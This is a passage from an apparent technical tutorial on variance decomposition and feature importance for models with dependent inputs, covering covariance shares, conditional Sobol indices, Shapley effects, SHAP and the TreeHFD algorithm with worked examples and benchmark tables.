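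The calculation also shows a mistake in an example by Chastaing and colleagues. For $x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ with dependent inputs, they list the main effects as $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the interaction as $x_1x_2$ minus its average. That interaction violates their own orthogonality condition because it is not orthogonal to $x_1^2$ under their input distribution, so the main effects need to include part of $x_1x_2$.

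### A fact about the model or about the data?

The main effects describe how a particular model behaves over a particular input distribution, and a change in either can change them. The formula $x_1x_2$ contains no square and stays the same when $\rho$ goes from 0 to $1/2$, so the squared terms in its new main effects appear because the distribution changed. They also depend on the model, since the main effects of $x_1 + x_2$ have no squared terms under the same inputs.

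Classical terms also change with the input distribution, but when the inputs are dependent, their separate distributions no longer suffice to determine the terms. Here the main effects appear even though each input's own distribution stays the same.

The curve for $f_1$ therefore shows the part of the model that an additive one could reproduce, not the effect of changing $x_1$ alone. At $\rho = 1/2$, moving $x_1$ from 1 to 2 raises $f_1$ by 1.2, but the output rises by only 0.5 if $x_2$ stays at 0.5, and falls by 0.5 if $x_2$ stays at $-0.5$. The change in the interaction term accounts for the difference in each case. Fitting the best additive model to a large sample of these outputs would give the two curves $0.4(x_i^2 - 1)$. In a population with independent inputs, both curves would be zero.

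The choice of method matters as much as the distribution. For the same model and inputs, the four ways of drawing a centred curve for $x_1$ give different answers:

| Method | Curve for $x_1$ | At $\rho = 1/2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal averaging | $0$ | $0$ |
| Accumulated local effects | $\frac{\rho}{2}(x_1^2 - 1)$ | $0.25(x_1^2 - 1)$ |
| Generalized decomposition | $\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_1^2 - 1)$ | $0.4(x_1^2 - 1)$ |
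| Conditional averaging | $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$ | $0.5(x_1^2 - 1)$ |

Conditional averaging gives the steepest curve because it includes the part of $x_2$'s effect that can be predicted from $x_1$. The generalized decomposition fits both main effects together, so it does not count their shared part twice. Marginal averaging gives a flat line because it pairs each value of $x_1$ with positive and negative values of $x_2$ equally often, including combinations that are rare in the data.

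Il Idrissi and colleagues note that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that other conditions could lead to other decompositions. For a fitted model, the advantage of hierarchical orthogonality is that it gives the unused input in $f(x) = x_1$ no term and depends on the model's outputs only at combinations of inputs that can occur. Conditional and marginal averaging each have only one of these properties.

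## Sharing out variance among dependent inputs

The generalized decomposition splits a model into terms when its inputs are dependent, but the variances of those terms no longer add up to the output variance. In town B, for instance, the main effects have variances of 4 and 1, and their covariance adds 2.4. Measures of importance for dependent inputs differ mainly in how they treat this covariance contribution.

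### Covariance shares

One option is to give each term half of every covariance that involves it. Since the model is the sum of its terms,

$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \mathrm{Cov}(f,f) = \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \mathrm{Cov}(f_u, f).$$

The **covariance share** of a term is its part of this sum:

$$S_u^{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f_u,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f_u) + \sum_{v \neq u} \mathrm{Cov}(f_u,f_v)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

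The shares always add up to 1, and they equal the ordinary Sobol indices when the inputs are independent. In town B, size gets $(4 + 1.2)/7.4 = 0.703$ and balcony gets $(1 + 1.2)/7.4 = 0.297$.

The product $f(x) = x_1x_2$ also has an interaction. For normal inputs with variance 1 and correlation $\rho = 1/2$, its main effects are $0.4(x_1^2 - 1)$ and $0.4(x_2^2 - 1)$. Each squared input has variance 2, so each main effect has variance $0.4^2 \times 2 = 0.32$. The squared inputs have covariance $2\rho^2 = 0.5$, so the main effects have covariance $0.4^2 \times 0.5 = 0.08$. The output has variance $1 + \rho^2 = 1.25$. The interaction is orthogonal to both main effects, so its variance is the remainder, $1.25 - 2 \times 0.32 - 2 \times 0.08 = 0.45$. Dividing these variances and covariances by 1.25 gives the shares.

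| Term | From its variance | From covariances | Covariance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.256 | 0.064 | 0.32 |
| $f_2$ | 0.256 | 0.064 | 0.32 |
| $f_{12}$ | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sum | 0.872 | 0.128 | 1 |

For other correlations, the interaction's share is $\big((1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)\big)^2$. It falls from 1 for independent inputs to 0.36 at $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.011 at $\rho = 0.9$, although the model's formula stays the same. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) reports that correlation can also change the ranking of the inputs.

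Potts and Weidensager define and estimate the covariance part with a sum over only those sets $v$ that overlap with $u$ and are not contained in it. Leaving out the sets contained in $u$ doesn't change the sum, because hierarchical orthogonality makes those covariances zero, but leaving out the sets that share no input with $u$ can change it. With two inputs, the restricted sum is always zero, so the shares in the product example would add up to 0.872 and those in town B to 0.676. The restriction looks like a mistake, since the paper describes the two parts as the term's contributions to the variance of the output. It does not affect which terms the algorithm chooses, because that choice uses only the variance part.

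For a model without interactions, pick-freeze already estimates covariance shares. In such a model, replacing $x_i$ in a row of $A$ with its value from $B$ changes the output by the difference between two values of $f_i$. The Saltelli estimator multiplies this difference by the output for the row of $B$. Because the two rows are independent, the average product is $\mathrm{Cov}(f_i, f)$. This is why the Saltelli estimate for size in town B converged to 0.703 instead of the first-order index of 0.914.

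### Negative shares

A covariance share can be negative. Consider $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, where both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The variance of the output is $4 + 1 - 3.2 = 1.8$, and the covariance between the terms $2x_1$ and $-x_2$ is $-1.6$. The shares are

$$S_1^{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{4 - 1.6}{1.8} = 1.33, \qquad S_2^{\mathrm{cov}} = \frac{1 - 1.6}{1.8} = -0.33.$$

The second term lowers the variance of the output from 4 to 1.8. When $x_1$ is high, $x_2$ is usually high too, so subtracting $x_2$ cancels part of the rise in the output.

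If we multiply the term $f_u$ by $1 + \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$, the variance of the output changes by about $2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_u,f)$, so its standard deviation changes by a fraction $\varepsilon S_u^{\mathrm{cov}}$. Making the coefficient of $x_2$ 1% larger in magnitude, from $-1$ to $-1.01$, therefore lowers the standard deviation by 0.33%, while the same change to the coefficient of $x_1$ raises it by 1.33%.

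A negative share is not a problem under this reading, but it is a poor measure of importance. Owen and Prieur, in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, object that an unused input gets a share of zero and so ranks above a used input with a negative share. Ranking by absolute value would not help. If the correlation in the example is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the variance and covariance of the second term cancel, so its share is zero even though $x_2$ still has a coefficient of $-1$.

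Reporting the variance and covariance parts separately avoids this confusion. At a correlation of 0.8, they are 2.22 and $-0.89$ for the first term, and 0.56 and $-0.89$ for the second. The variance parts are never negative, but they need not add up to 1. In one of Potts and Weidensager's tests with correlated normal inputs, the variance parts of the four main terms add up to 1.27.

Covariance shares also depend on the choice of decomposition. For $x_1 + x_2$ with variances of 1 and correlation $\rho$, the generalized decomposition has terms $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a share of one half. If we instead apply the classical formula to conditional averages, the main effects are $(1+\rho)x_1$ and $(1+\rho)x_2$, and the interaction is $-\rho(x_1+x_2)$. The shares are then $(1+\rho)/2$, $(1+\rho)/2$ and $-\rho$, the same values as in an example from *An Approximation Theoretic Perspective of Sobol'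 Indices with Dependent Variables* (2018).

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, use these conditional terms and take a pair's negative share as a sign of redundancy, meaning that the two inputs carry overlapping information. They call a positive share synergy. With $\rho = -0.5$, the pair in this example has a share of $+0.5$, because the two inputs together explain more variance than the sum of what each explains alone. The model is a plain sum, so neither redundancy nor synergy in this sense implies that its inputs interact.

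### Conditional first-order and total indices

Another approach keeps the original definitions of the first-order and total indices but drops the requirement that shares add up to 1. The conditional first-order index is still the share of variance that learning $x_i$ alone removes on average, and the conditional total index is the share that remains on average when $x_i$ is the only unknown input. Kucherenko, Tarantola and Annoni published a method for estimating these indices in 2012.

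In town B, the first-order indices are 0.914 for size and 0.654 for balcony, which add up to 1.57. The total indices are 0.346 and 0.086, which add up to 0.43. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) warns that ordinary Sobol indices carry redundant information when inputs are dependent and can mislead.

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss, 2021) uses two overlapping circles to illustrate the problem for linear regression. The overlap is variance that either input could explain. Some measures assign it to both inputs, some to neither, and some give half to each. In town B, only size can explain 0.346 of the variance, only balcony can explain 0.086, and the overlap is 0.568. The first-order index of size includes the whole overlap, while its total index includes none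 of it.

Two overlapping circles can't always show how inputs share variance, because the overlap can be negative. For $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the output is only 0.4. On its own, $x_1$ explains 10% of that variance, because $x_2$ usually moves in the same direction and cancels most of the change. Once $x_2$ is known, $x_1$ explains the remaining 90%, so the overlap would have to be $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$.

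When inputs are independent, a total index above the first-order index means that the input interacts with others. This test fails for dependent inputs, because dependence alone can make the total index larger or smaller than the first-order index. In the same example, the two indices differ by 0.8 for each input, although the model has no interactions.

The simplest remedy is to treat dependent inputs as a group. If the flat's size and balcony are independent of its location, an index for size and balcony together has its usual meaning. Jacques and others proposed this in 2006, but as Il Idrissi and colleagues note, it gives no information about the individual inputs in a group.

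### Removing the dependence first

Another method transforms the inputs so that they become independent and then applies the classical decomposition. For two normal inputs with variance 1, the analyst keeps $x_1$ and replaces $x_2$ with the part that $x_1$ cannot predict:

$$z_2 = \frac{x_2 - \rho x_1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}.$$

We can write $x_2 = \rho x_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_2$, where the new input $z_2$ is independent of $x_1$ and also has variance 1. This substitution turns the model into a function of independent inputs, which has ordinary Sobol indices.

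The result depends on the order in which the analyst treats the inputs. Take $f(x) = x_1$. If $x_1$ comes first, it gets an index of 1 and $z_2$ gets zero. If $x_2$ comes first, the model becomes $\rho x_2 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_1$, so $x_2$ gets $\rho^2$ and $z_1$, the new part of $x_1$, gets $1-\rho^2$. The first input gets all the variance it can predict, including what it shares with other inputs, and the last gets only the variance that the others cannot predict.

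Mara and Tarantola placed each input both first and last in the ordering to give it a correlated and an uncorrelated contribution. According to Il Idrissi and colleagues, later work extended this to four indices per input, which fully capture the effects of correlation but are still hard to estimate in practice. These are a first-order and a total index with the input placed first, and the same two with it placed last.

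For the product $x_1x_2$ at $\rho = 1/2$, putting $x_1$ first gives

$$f = \tfrac12 x_1^2 + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\,x_1z_2.$$

The two parts have variances of 0.5 and 0.75. When $x_1$ comes first, its first-order index is 0.4 and its total index is 1. When it comes last, they are 0 and 0.6. By symmetry, $x_2$ has the same four indices. The difference between the total and first-order indices in each position comes from the product of $x_1$ and $z_2$. For $x_1 - x_2$, the two indices are equal in each position, at 0.1 in first place and 0.9 in last. The four indices therefore separate interaction from dependence in these two examples.

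They do not do so in general, because the transformation can create interactions of its own. Suppose that $f(x) = x_2^2$ and $\rho = 0.8$. If $x_1$ comes first, then

$$x_2^2 = (0.8x_1 + 0.6z_2)^2 = 0.64x_1^2 + 0.36z_2^2 + 0.96x_1z_2,$$

and the last term accounts for 46% of the variance. A model that uses a single input now appears to have a strong interaction. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* rejects such transformations partly because they can make the model much more nonlinear, which can slow the convergence of approximations.

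### Shapley effects

Instead of choosing an order, the analyst can average over all of them. Reveal the inputs one at a time in a random order and record how much each one adds to the share of variance explained. The average addition is the input's **Shapley effect**. As a formula, with $C_u$ for the closed index of $u$ under conditional averaging,

$$\phi_i = \frac1d \sum_{u \subseteq [d]\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\big(C_{u \cup \{i\}} - C_u\big).$$

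Two inputs can be ordered in only two ways, so each input's effect is the average of its conditional first-order and total indices. In town B, size gets $(0.914 + 0.346)/2 = 0.630$ and balcony gets $(0.654 + 0.086)/2 = 0.370$. Each input receives half of the overlap. For $f(x) = x_1$ with normal inputs, $x_1$ gets $1 - \rho^2/2$ and $x_2$ gets $\rho^2/2$.

The idea comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on dividing the earnings of a team among its members. He proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions:

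- The members' shares add up to the earnings of the whole team.
- Two members who always add the same amount get the same share.
- A member who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If the team plays two games, each member's share of the combined earnings is the sum of that member's shares in the two games.

Lindeman, Merenda and Gold applied the rule to the variance explained by a linear regression in 1980. Owen applied it to Sobol indices for independent inputs in 2014. In 2016, Song, Nelson and Staum recommended it for dependent inputs and named the result Shapley effects. They also showed that measuring the variance that remains when only the inputs in $u$ are unknown gives the same effects.

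Shapley effects cannot be negative, because learning another input never lowers the explained variance. Covariance shares are also Shapley values, at least for a model without interactions, but the value they give a group of inputs is the variance of the sum of the group's terms. In the model $2x_1 - x_2$ with correlation 0.8, this variance is 4 for the first term, 1 for the second and 1.8 for both. The second term contributes 1 on its own and $-2.2$ when added to the first, and the average of these, $-0.6$, is the numerator of its negative share. Shapley effects instead use the variance that the inputs explain, which is 1.44 for $x_1$, 0.36 for $x_2$ and 1.8 for both. The Shapley effects are then 0.8 and 0.2.

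Owen and Prieur's second reason for preferring Shapley effects is that they exist for any input distribution as long as the output has finite variance, whereas the generalized decomposition is unique only under conditions on that distribution. Shapley effects exist even when some combinations of inputs are impossible. Suppose only the points $(0,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ can occur, each with probability one third. For $f(x) = x_1$, the input $x_2$ explains a quarter of the variance alone and adds nothing once $x_1$ is known. The Shapley effects are 7/8 for $x_1$ and 1/8 for $x_2$.

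Shapley effects also stay the same if the analyst changes the units of an input or replaces it with its logarithm, because both versions carry the same information. If two inputs determine each other exactly, they get equal effects. Owen and Prieur's example is $10^6x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is always $10^6x_2$. The first input has a far larger coefficient and variance, but the output is a function of either input alone, so each gets half of the output variance.

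This last property is a serious weakness when explaining a fitted model. Adding an exact copy of an input to the data lowers the input's Shapley effect, even if the model ignores the copy and its predictions stay the same. In town B, a copy of size would lower the effect of size from 0.630 to 0.362. If the model uses only one input and no other input is related to it, one copy halves its effect and nine copies reduce it to a tenth. Shapley's third condition does not prevent this, because it concerns inputs that add no information, not inputs that the model doesn't use.

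Computing the effects also requires many conditional averages, because the formula involves every set of inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum's method uses a Monte Carlo sample instead of computing all of these averages.

### How the effects divide interactions

For independent inputs, the Shapley effect has a simple form:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{S_u}{|u|}.$$

The term $f_u$ counts towards the explained variance only once the last of its inputs is revealed. In a random order, each of its inputs is equally likely to be last, so each gets $S_u/|u|$. In the worked example $x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_1x_3$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ each get half of the interaction's 0.513, or 0.256. The effects are 0.641 for $x_1$, 0.103 for $x_2$, 0.256 for $x_3$ and zero for the unused $x_4$.

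The equal split also works for dependent inputs, but it divides the alternating sum of closed indices, $\sum_{v \subseteq u}(-1)^{|u|-|v|}C_v$, instead of the term variance $S_u$. For a pair of inputs in a model with no others, this sum is $1 - S_1 - S_2$, using conditional first-order indices. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* that covariances between terms enter this sum when inputs are dependent. For $f(x) = x_1$, $S_1 = 1$ and $S_2 = \rho^2$, so the sum is $-\rho^2$. Adding half of it to each first-order index gives $1 - \rho^2/2$ for $x_1$ and $\rho^2/2$ for $x_2$.

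Da Veiga points out that an input's Shapley effect therefore mixes its interactions with its correlations. For two normal inputs with equal variances, both effects are one half for $x_1 + x_2$, which has no interaction, and for $x_1x_2$ with independent inputs, which is a pure interaction. Both are also one half for $x_1x_2$ with correlation $\rho = 1/2$, so the effects don't distinguish these three cases.

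### Single predictions and SHAP

The same rule can divide one prediction instead of the variance. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, starts from the average prediction and reveals the inputs of one record in a random order. The SHAP value of an input is the average change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed. In terms of the decomposition,

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{f_u(x_u)}{|u|}.$$

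At the point $(0.5, -1, 1, 0.3)$, the worked example has the constant $1/3$ and the terms $f_1 = 0.5$, $f_2 = 2/3$ and $f_{13} = 1$. Splitting the interaction $f_{13}$ equally between $x_1$ and $x_3$ gives SHAP values of 1 for $x_1$, $2/3$ for $x_2$, 0.5 for $x_3$ and 0 for $x_4$. These values and the constant add up to the prediction of 2.5.

The terms in this formula come from the classical recursion, so they depend on how the analyst handles the inputs not yet revealed. Fumagalli and colleagues compare conditional averaging, marginal averaging and setting those inputs to baseline values, as in the anchored decomposition. They prove that conditional and marginal averaging agree when the inputs are independent. For a linear model, marginal averaging also agrees with a baseline at the average of each input, even if the inputs are dependent. With that baseline, all three agree if the inputs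 are independent and the model is linear in each input separately, such as a product of the inputs.

With dependent inputs, the versions can give very different results. For example, for the product $x_1x_2$ at $\rho = 1/2$, the prediction at the point $(2,1)$ is 2 and the average prediction is 0.5.

| Known inputs | Conditional average | Marginal average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | 2 | 0 |
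| $x_2 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| both | 2 | 2 |
| **SHAP value of $x_1$** | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| **SHAP value of $x_2$** | 0 | 0.75 |

Conditional SHAP credits $x_1$ with the whole difference of 1.5. The expected prediction given $x_1 = 2$ is already 2, and learning that $x_2 = 1$ doesn't change the expected prediction, whether before or after learning $x_1$. Marginal SHAP treats the two factors alike because it ignores the dependence between them.

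Conditional SHAP values are linked to Shapley effects through a covariance. The covariance between a conditional average and the output equals the variance of the conditional average. Since a SHAP value is a weighted sum of such averages,

$$\phi_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\phi_i(x), f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}.$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is the SHAP value for one record and $\phi_i$ is the Shapley effect. The variance of the SHAP values is different from the Shapley effect. For example, if the output is the product of two independent random signs, each SHAP value is half the output and has a variance of 0.25, while each Shapley effect is 0.5.

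SHAP values hide interactions just as Shapley effects do. Enouen and Liu therefore suggest fitting an additive model to the same data and generally trusting SHAP if the additive model predicts as well as the original. This check is reasonable for independent inputs but not sufficient for dependent ones. Enouen and Liu themselves prove that SHAP avoids the problem only if the conditional decomposition has no interactions, and that some additive models fail this condition as soon as inputs are correlated. For example, the model $f(x) = x_1$ is additive and passes the check, but conditional SHAP still assigns $\rho x_2/2$ to the unused input $x_2$.

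### When inputs influence one another

Averaging over all orders treats every order as equally reasonable. If one input affects another, an order that puts causes before effects is more reasonable than the others. Gao and Zhao extend the analysis of variance to this case with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They separate each input's response to its causes from the variation that those causes do not determine. They assume that this remaining variation is independent across inputs, so the classical decomposition applies to it.

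In the earlier example, where $f(x) = x_1$ and the two normal inputs are correlated, the shares depend on which input influences the other. If $x_1$ influences $x_2$, all the variation in the output originates in $x_1$, and $x_2$ gets zero. If $x_2$ influences $x_1$, a share $\rho^2$ originates in $x_2$, although the model does not use it. The fitted model and the joint distribution of the inputs are identical in both cases, so the analyst has to know the causal direction from another source.

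Even a correct diagram can leave some indices undetermined. Suppose that builders in town B choose a flat's size first, and that size then influences whether they add a balcony. In the data, 20% of small flats and 80% of large flats have a balcony, but we cannot tell from this which large flats would still have had one if they had been small.

If every flat that would have a balcony when small would also have one when large, 20% of flats have a balcony at either size and another 20% have one at neither. The rent of these flats differs by 4 between the two sizes, so its variance is 4. The other 60% have a balcony only if large, so their rent differs by 6 and its variance is 9. The average variance across all flats is 7, and the causal total index of size is $7/7.4 = 0.946$. If whether a flat would have a balcony when large is unrelated to whether it would have one when small, the index is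 0.957 instead. In both cases, the balcony's own variation has a total index of 0.086.

Gao and Zhao resolve this ambiguity by assuming comonotonicity, which here means the first possibility. The assumption seems harmless for flats, where the two answers are close, but the recorded data cannot show whether it holds. The method also requires the diagram to include any common cause of two inputs. If size and balcony both depend on the year of construction and the diagram omits it, their own sources of variation are not independent, and size's share may include variance caused by the year of construction.

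### Choosing a measure

The measures disagree because they quantify different things, and most of them give different values for the model $f(x) = x_1$ with two correlated normal inputs. The marginal total index in the table is computed by redrawing $x_i$ independently of the other inputs.

| Question about an input | Measure | Value for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model use it? | Marginal total index | 0 |
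| Would strengthening its main effect widen or narrow the spread of outputs? | Covariance share | 0 |
| How much would learning it alone reduce uncertainty about the output? | Conditional first-order index | $\rho^2$ |
| How much uncertainty would remain if it were the only unknown input? | Conditional total index | 0 |
| What is its part in a division of the variance with no negative shares? | Shapley effect | $\rho^2/2$ |
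| How much of the output's variation originates in it, directly or through other inputs? | Causal total index | 0 if $x_1$ influences $x_2$; $\rho^2$ if $x_2$ influences $x_1$ |

Three of the zeros have different meanings. The marginal total index is zero because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. The conditional total index is zero because the other input already determines the output. It would also be zero if the model used $x_2$ but $x_2$ were an exact copy of $x_1$. The covariance share is zero because $x_2$ has no main effect here, but it can also be zero for a term whose variance and covariances cancel.

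Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model uses applicants' postcodes. A positive Shapley effect does not show that it does, because postcodes correlate with income and the model may use only income. The marginal total index tests this directly, though its size depends partly on the model's predictions for unlikely combinations of postcode and income. If the regulator instead wants to know how well postcodes predict the lender's decisions, whether or not the model uses them, the right measure is the conditional first-order index.

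## Computing the terms of a trained model from dependent data

The generalized decomposition of $x_1x_2$ took only a few lines of algebra because the model and the input distribution both had simple formulas. For a trained model, the analyst usually has only a table of recorded inputs and a program that returns predictions, and must calculate the terms from those.

Purification, an early algorithm for this task, also needed the input distribution. Since 2025, researchers have published methods that use only recorded inputs: one for models built from decision trees, one for categorical inputs and one for continuous inputs.

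### Moving averages out of a table

In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2020), Lengerich, Tan and colleagues work with interactions stored as tables. For two inputs, the table has a row for each value of one input and a column for each value of the other. The interaction satisfies hierarchical orthogonality when the probability-weighted average of every row and every column is zero. Purification subtracts each row's average from every cell in the row and adds it to the main effect of the row input at that row's value, so the sum of the terms stays the same. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until all the averages are zero.

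Suppose a model returns 1 for a large flat with a balcony and 0 for any other flat. This function is the logical AND of the two inputs. In town B, 40% of flats are small without a balcony, 40% are large with a balcony, 10% are small with a balcony, and 10% are large without one.

The average output is 0 for small flats and 0.8 for large ones. Moving these averages into the main effect of size leaves 0 and 0 in the row for small flats, and $-0.8$ and 0.2 in the row for large flats. The columns now average $-0.16$ for flats without a balcony and 0.16 for flats with one. Moving these averages into the main effect of balcony makes the row averages nonzero again, at 0.096 for small flats and $-0.096$ for large ones.

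Each move is 0.6 times the size of the one before, and 0.6 is the correlation between the two inputs. The moves into the balcony effect therefore form a geometric series:

$$0.16 + 0.0576 + 0.0207 + \cdots = \frac{0.16}{1 - 0.36} = 0.25.$$

After the average of each main effect has moved into the constant, the terms are as follows.

| Flat | Share in town B | Output | Constant | Size | Balcony | Interaction |
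|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no balcony | 40% | 0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.1 |
| Small, balcony | 10% | 0 | 0.4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.4 |
| Large, no balcony | 10% | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.4 |
| Large, balcony | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

In town A, where the inputs are independent and all four kinds of flat are equally common, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. The constant is 0.25 and the main effects are again $\pm 0.25$, but the interaction is 0.25 where the inputs agree and $-0.25$ where they differ. The interaction accounts for a third of the output's variance in town A and a sixth in town B. In town B, the sum of the constant and main effects is within 0.1 of the correct output for the common flats and off by 0.4 for the rare ones.

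Purification slows down as the dependence grows. For two yes-or-no inputs with a correlation of 0.99, shrinking the leftover averages to 1% of their original size takes about 460 moves. The algorithm also requires the probability of every cell, which is a greater obstacle. An analyst can estimate these probabilities for two yes-or-no inputs by counting records, but a table for six inputs with ten intervals each has a million cells, most of which would be empty in an ordinary dataset.

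### A separate grid for each tree

Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, decomposes a tree ensemble one tree at a time, which avoids estimating the whole distribution. It is named after the Hoeffding functional decomposition.

A tree can compute the AND function by splitting all flats on size and then splitting only the large ones on balcony. This gives three leaves, the final groups that each receive one prediction. TreeHFD extends each threshold the tree uses across the whole range of the other inputs, which here gives a grid of four cells. A tree that cuts $x_1$ at three thresholds and $x_2$ at two gives a grid of $4 \times 3 = 12$ cells.

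The tree's output is constant within each cell. Bénard proves that its terms are also constant within cells if we replace the input density in each cell with its average over that cell. Each main effect is then a short list of numbers, and each interaction is a small table. The AND tree has nine unknown numbers: one for the constant, two for each main effect and four for the interaction.

TreeHFD finds these numbers by minimising a sum of two parts:

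$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(T(x^{(i)}) - \sum_u f_u(x_u^{(i)})\Big)^2 + \sum_{u \neq \varnothing}\sum_{r} q_r\,\bar f_{u,r}^{\;2}.$$

Here $T$ is the tree's prediction and $x^{(1)}, \ldots, x^{(n)}$ are the recorded inputs. The first part measures how far the terms are from adding up to the tree. The second part penalises terms that break hierarchical orthogonality. Each $r$ is a row of the grid for $u$, a set of cells that differ in only one input. $q_r$ is the share of records in the row, and $\bar f_{u,r}$ is the average of $f_u$ over those records. A main effect has a single row containing all the records, so its penalty is its squared average.

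This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and the relative weight of its two parts doesn't need tuning. As in purification, moving a row's average into a lower-order term leaves the sum unchanged, so the terms can satisfy orthogonality without worsening the fit.

TreeHFD solves the problem separately for each tree and adds the results. Combining the thresholds of all the trees into one grid would produce far more empty cells. The calculation uses the records only through counts, so its running time is proportional to the number of records. The running time also grows exponentially with tree depth, so the method suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees better than random forests. For deep trees, Bénard removes the splits below a chosen depth and considers only sets of inputs that appear together near the top of the tree. By default, TreeHFD also leaves out interactions among three or more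 inputs.

Bénard proves that the estimated terms of a fixed ensemble converge to the exact ones as the number of records grows, if the algorithm includes interactions up to the depth of the trees. The theorem does not give a convergence rate. The limiting terms of each tree satisfy hierarchical orthogonality on that tree's own grid. The sums of these terms over many trees satisfy it only approximately because the grids differ, but the discrepancy is small if the input density varies little within cells.

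### How accurate TreeHFD is

To test the algorithm, Bénard chose a function with known terms:

$$\sin(2\pi x_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4.$$

The six inputs are normal with variance 1 and a correlation of $1/2$ between every pair, and the function does not use the last two. Each product has the decomposition calculated earlier, with main effects of $0.4(x_i^2 - 1)$. Bénard trained an XGBoost model with 100 trees on 5,000 noisy examples and compared its estimated terms with the true ones.

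He did the same with TreeSHAP, a fast method for calculating SHAP values from the structure of the trees. One version outputs pairwise interactions separately, so its results can also serve as a decomposition. The table gives mean squared errors averaged over ten repetitions, next to the variance of each true term.

| Term | Variance of the term | Error of TreeHFD | Error of TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
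| $f_1$ | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| $f_2$ | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| $f_3$ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| $f_4$ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| $f_5$ and $f_6$ | 0 | 0.002 each | 0.002 each |
| $f_{12}$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| $f_{34}$ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

TreeHFD's error for the interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 9% of that term's variance, compared with 78% for TreeSHAP. The comparison favours TreeHFD because TreeSHAP was not designed to estimate these terms. However, TreeSHAP's results were even farther from the decompositions that correspond to marginal and conditional SHAP, except for the main effect of $x_2$ under marginal averaging.

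More data helped only TreeHFD, whose total error over all terms fell from 0.55 with 1,000 examples to 0.14 with 10,000, while TreeSHAP's stayed near 1.25. Part of TreeHFD's error comes from the XGBoost model, which differs from the true function but also improves with more data. Varying the tree depth from three to seven levels made little difference. The error for $f_{34}$ rose to 0.29 when a random forest replaced XGBoost. Bénard attributes this increase to the way forests choose their splits, one input at a time.

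Bénard also trained an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model built from main effects and selected pairwise interactions. Its terms were about as accurate as TreeHFD's, except that it gave the two unused inputs small main effects. With 40,000 examples, the combined error for these two inputs was still 0.025, compared with 0.0006 for TreeHFD.

The true terms are unknown for real data, but we can check whether the estimated terms add up to the model and are orthogonal. Bénard applied TreeHFD with main effects and pairwise interactions to XGBoost models for nine public datasets. The second column of results gives the share of the model's output variance that the terms failed to reproduce. The last two columns give the largest absolute correlation between an interaction and one of its main effects, among interactions with at least 1% of the output variance. A dash means no interaction reached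 that share.

| Dataset | Inputs | Variance not reproduced | Correlation, TreeHFD | Correlation, TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone age | 9 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Wing noise | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Bike rentals | 8 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| California housing | 8 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 0.4% | 0.003 | 0.33 |
| Nutrition | 7 | 3% | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Parkinson's disease | 19 | 1% | 0.07 | 0.18 |
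| Power plant output | 4 | 0.1% | – | 0.9 |
| Superconductivity | 81 | 1% | – | – |

These nine models behave almost like sums of main effects and pairwise interactions, but other models may not. For example, Park, Kim and colleagues found an important interaction among four inputs in Madelon, which is not among the nine. A small remainder also does not mean that a model predicts well. The terms reproduce 97% of the variance in the nutrition model's predictions, but the model explains only 20% of the variance in the outcomes.

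On the California data, TreeHFD's main effect of longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which TreeSHAP's curve barely shows. TreeSHAP assigns much of the effect to the interaction between longitude and latitude, which accounts for 16% of the output variance under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD. In the bike data, the main interaction is between the hour and the day of the week. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and in the middle of the day at weekends.

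TreeHFD's curves are also smoother. Bénard measured how much a main effect varies among records with nearly the same value of the input, as a share of the effect's total variance. For California housing, the average was 0.0007 with TreeHFD and 0.05 with TreeSHAP. This matters when explaining a single prediction, because with TreeSHAP a slight change in an input can change the explanation considerably.

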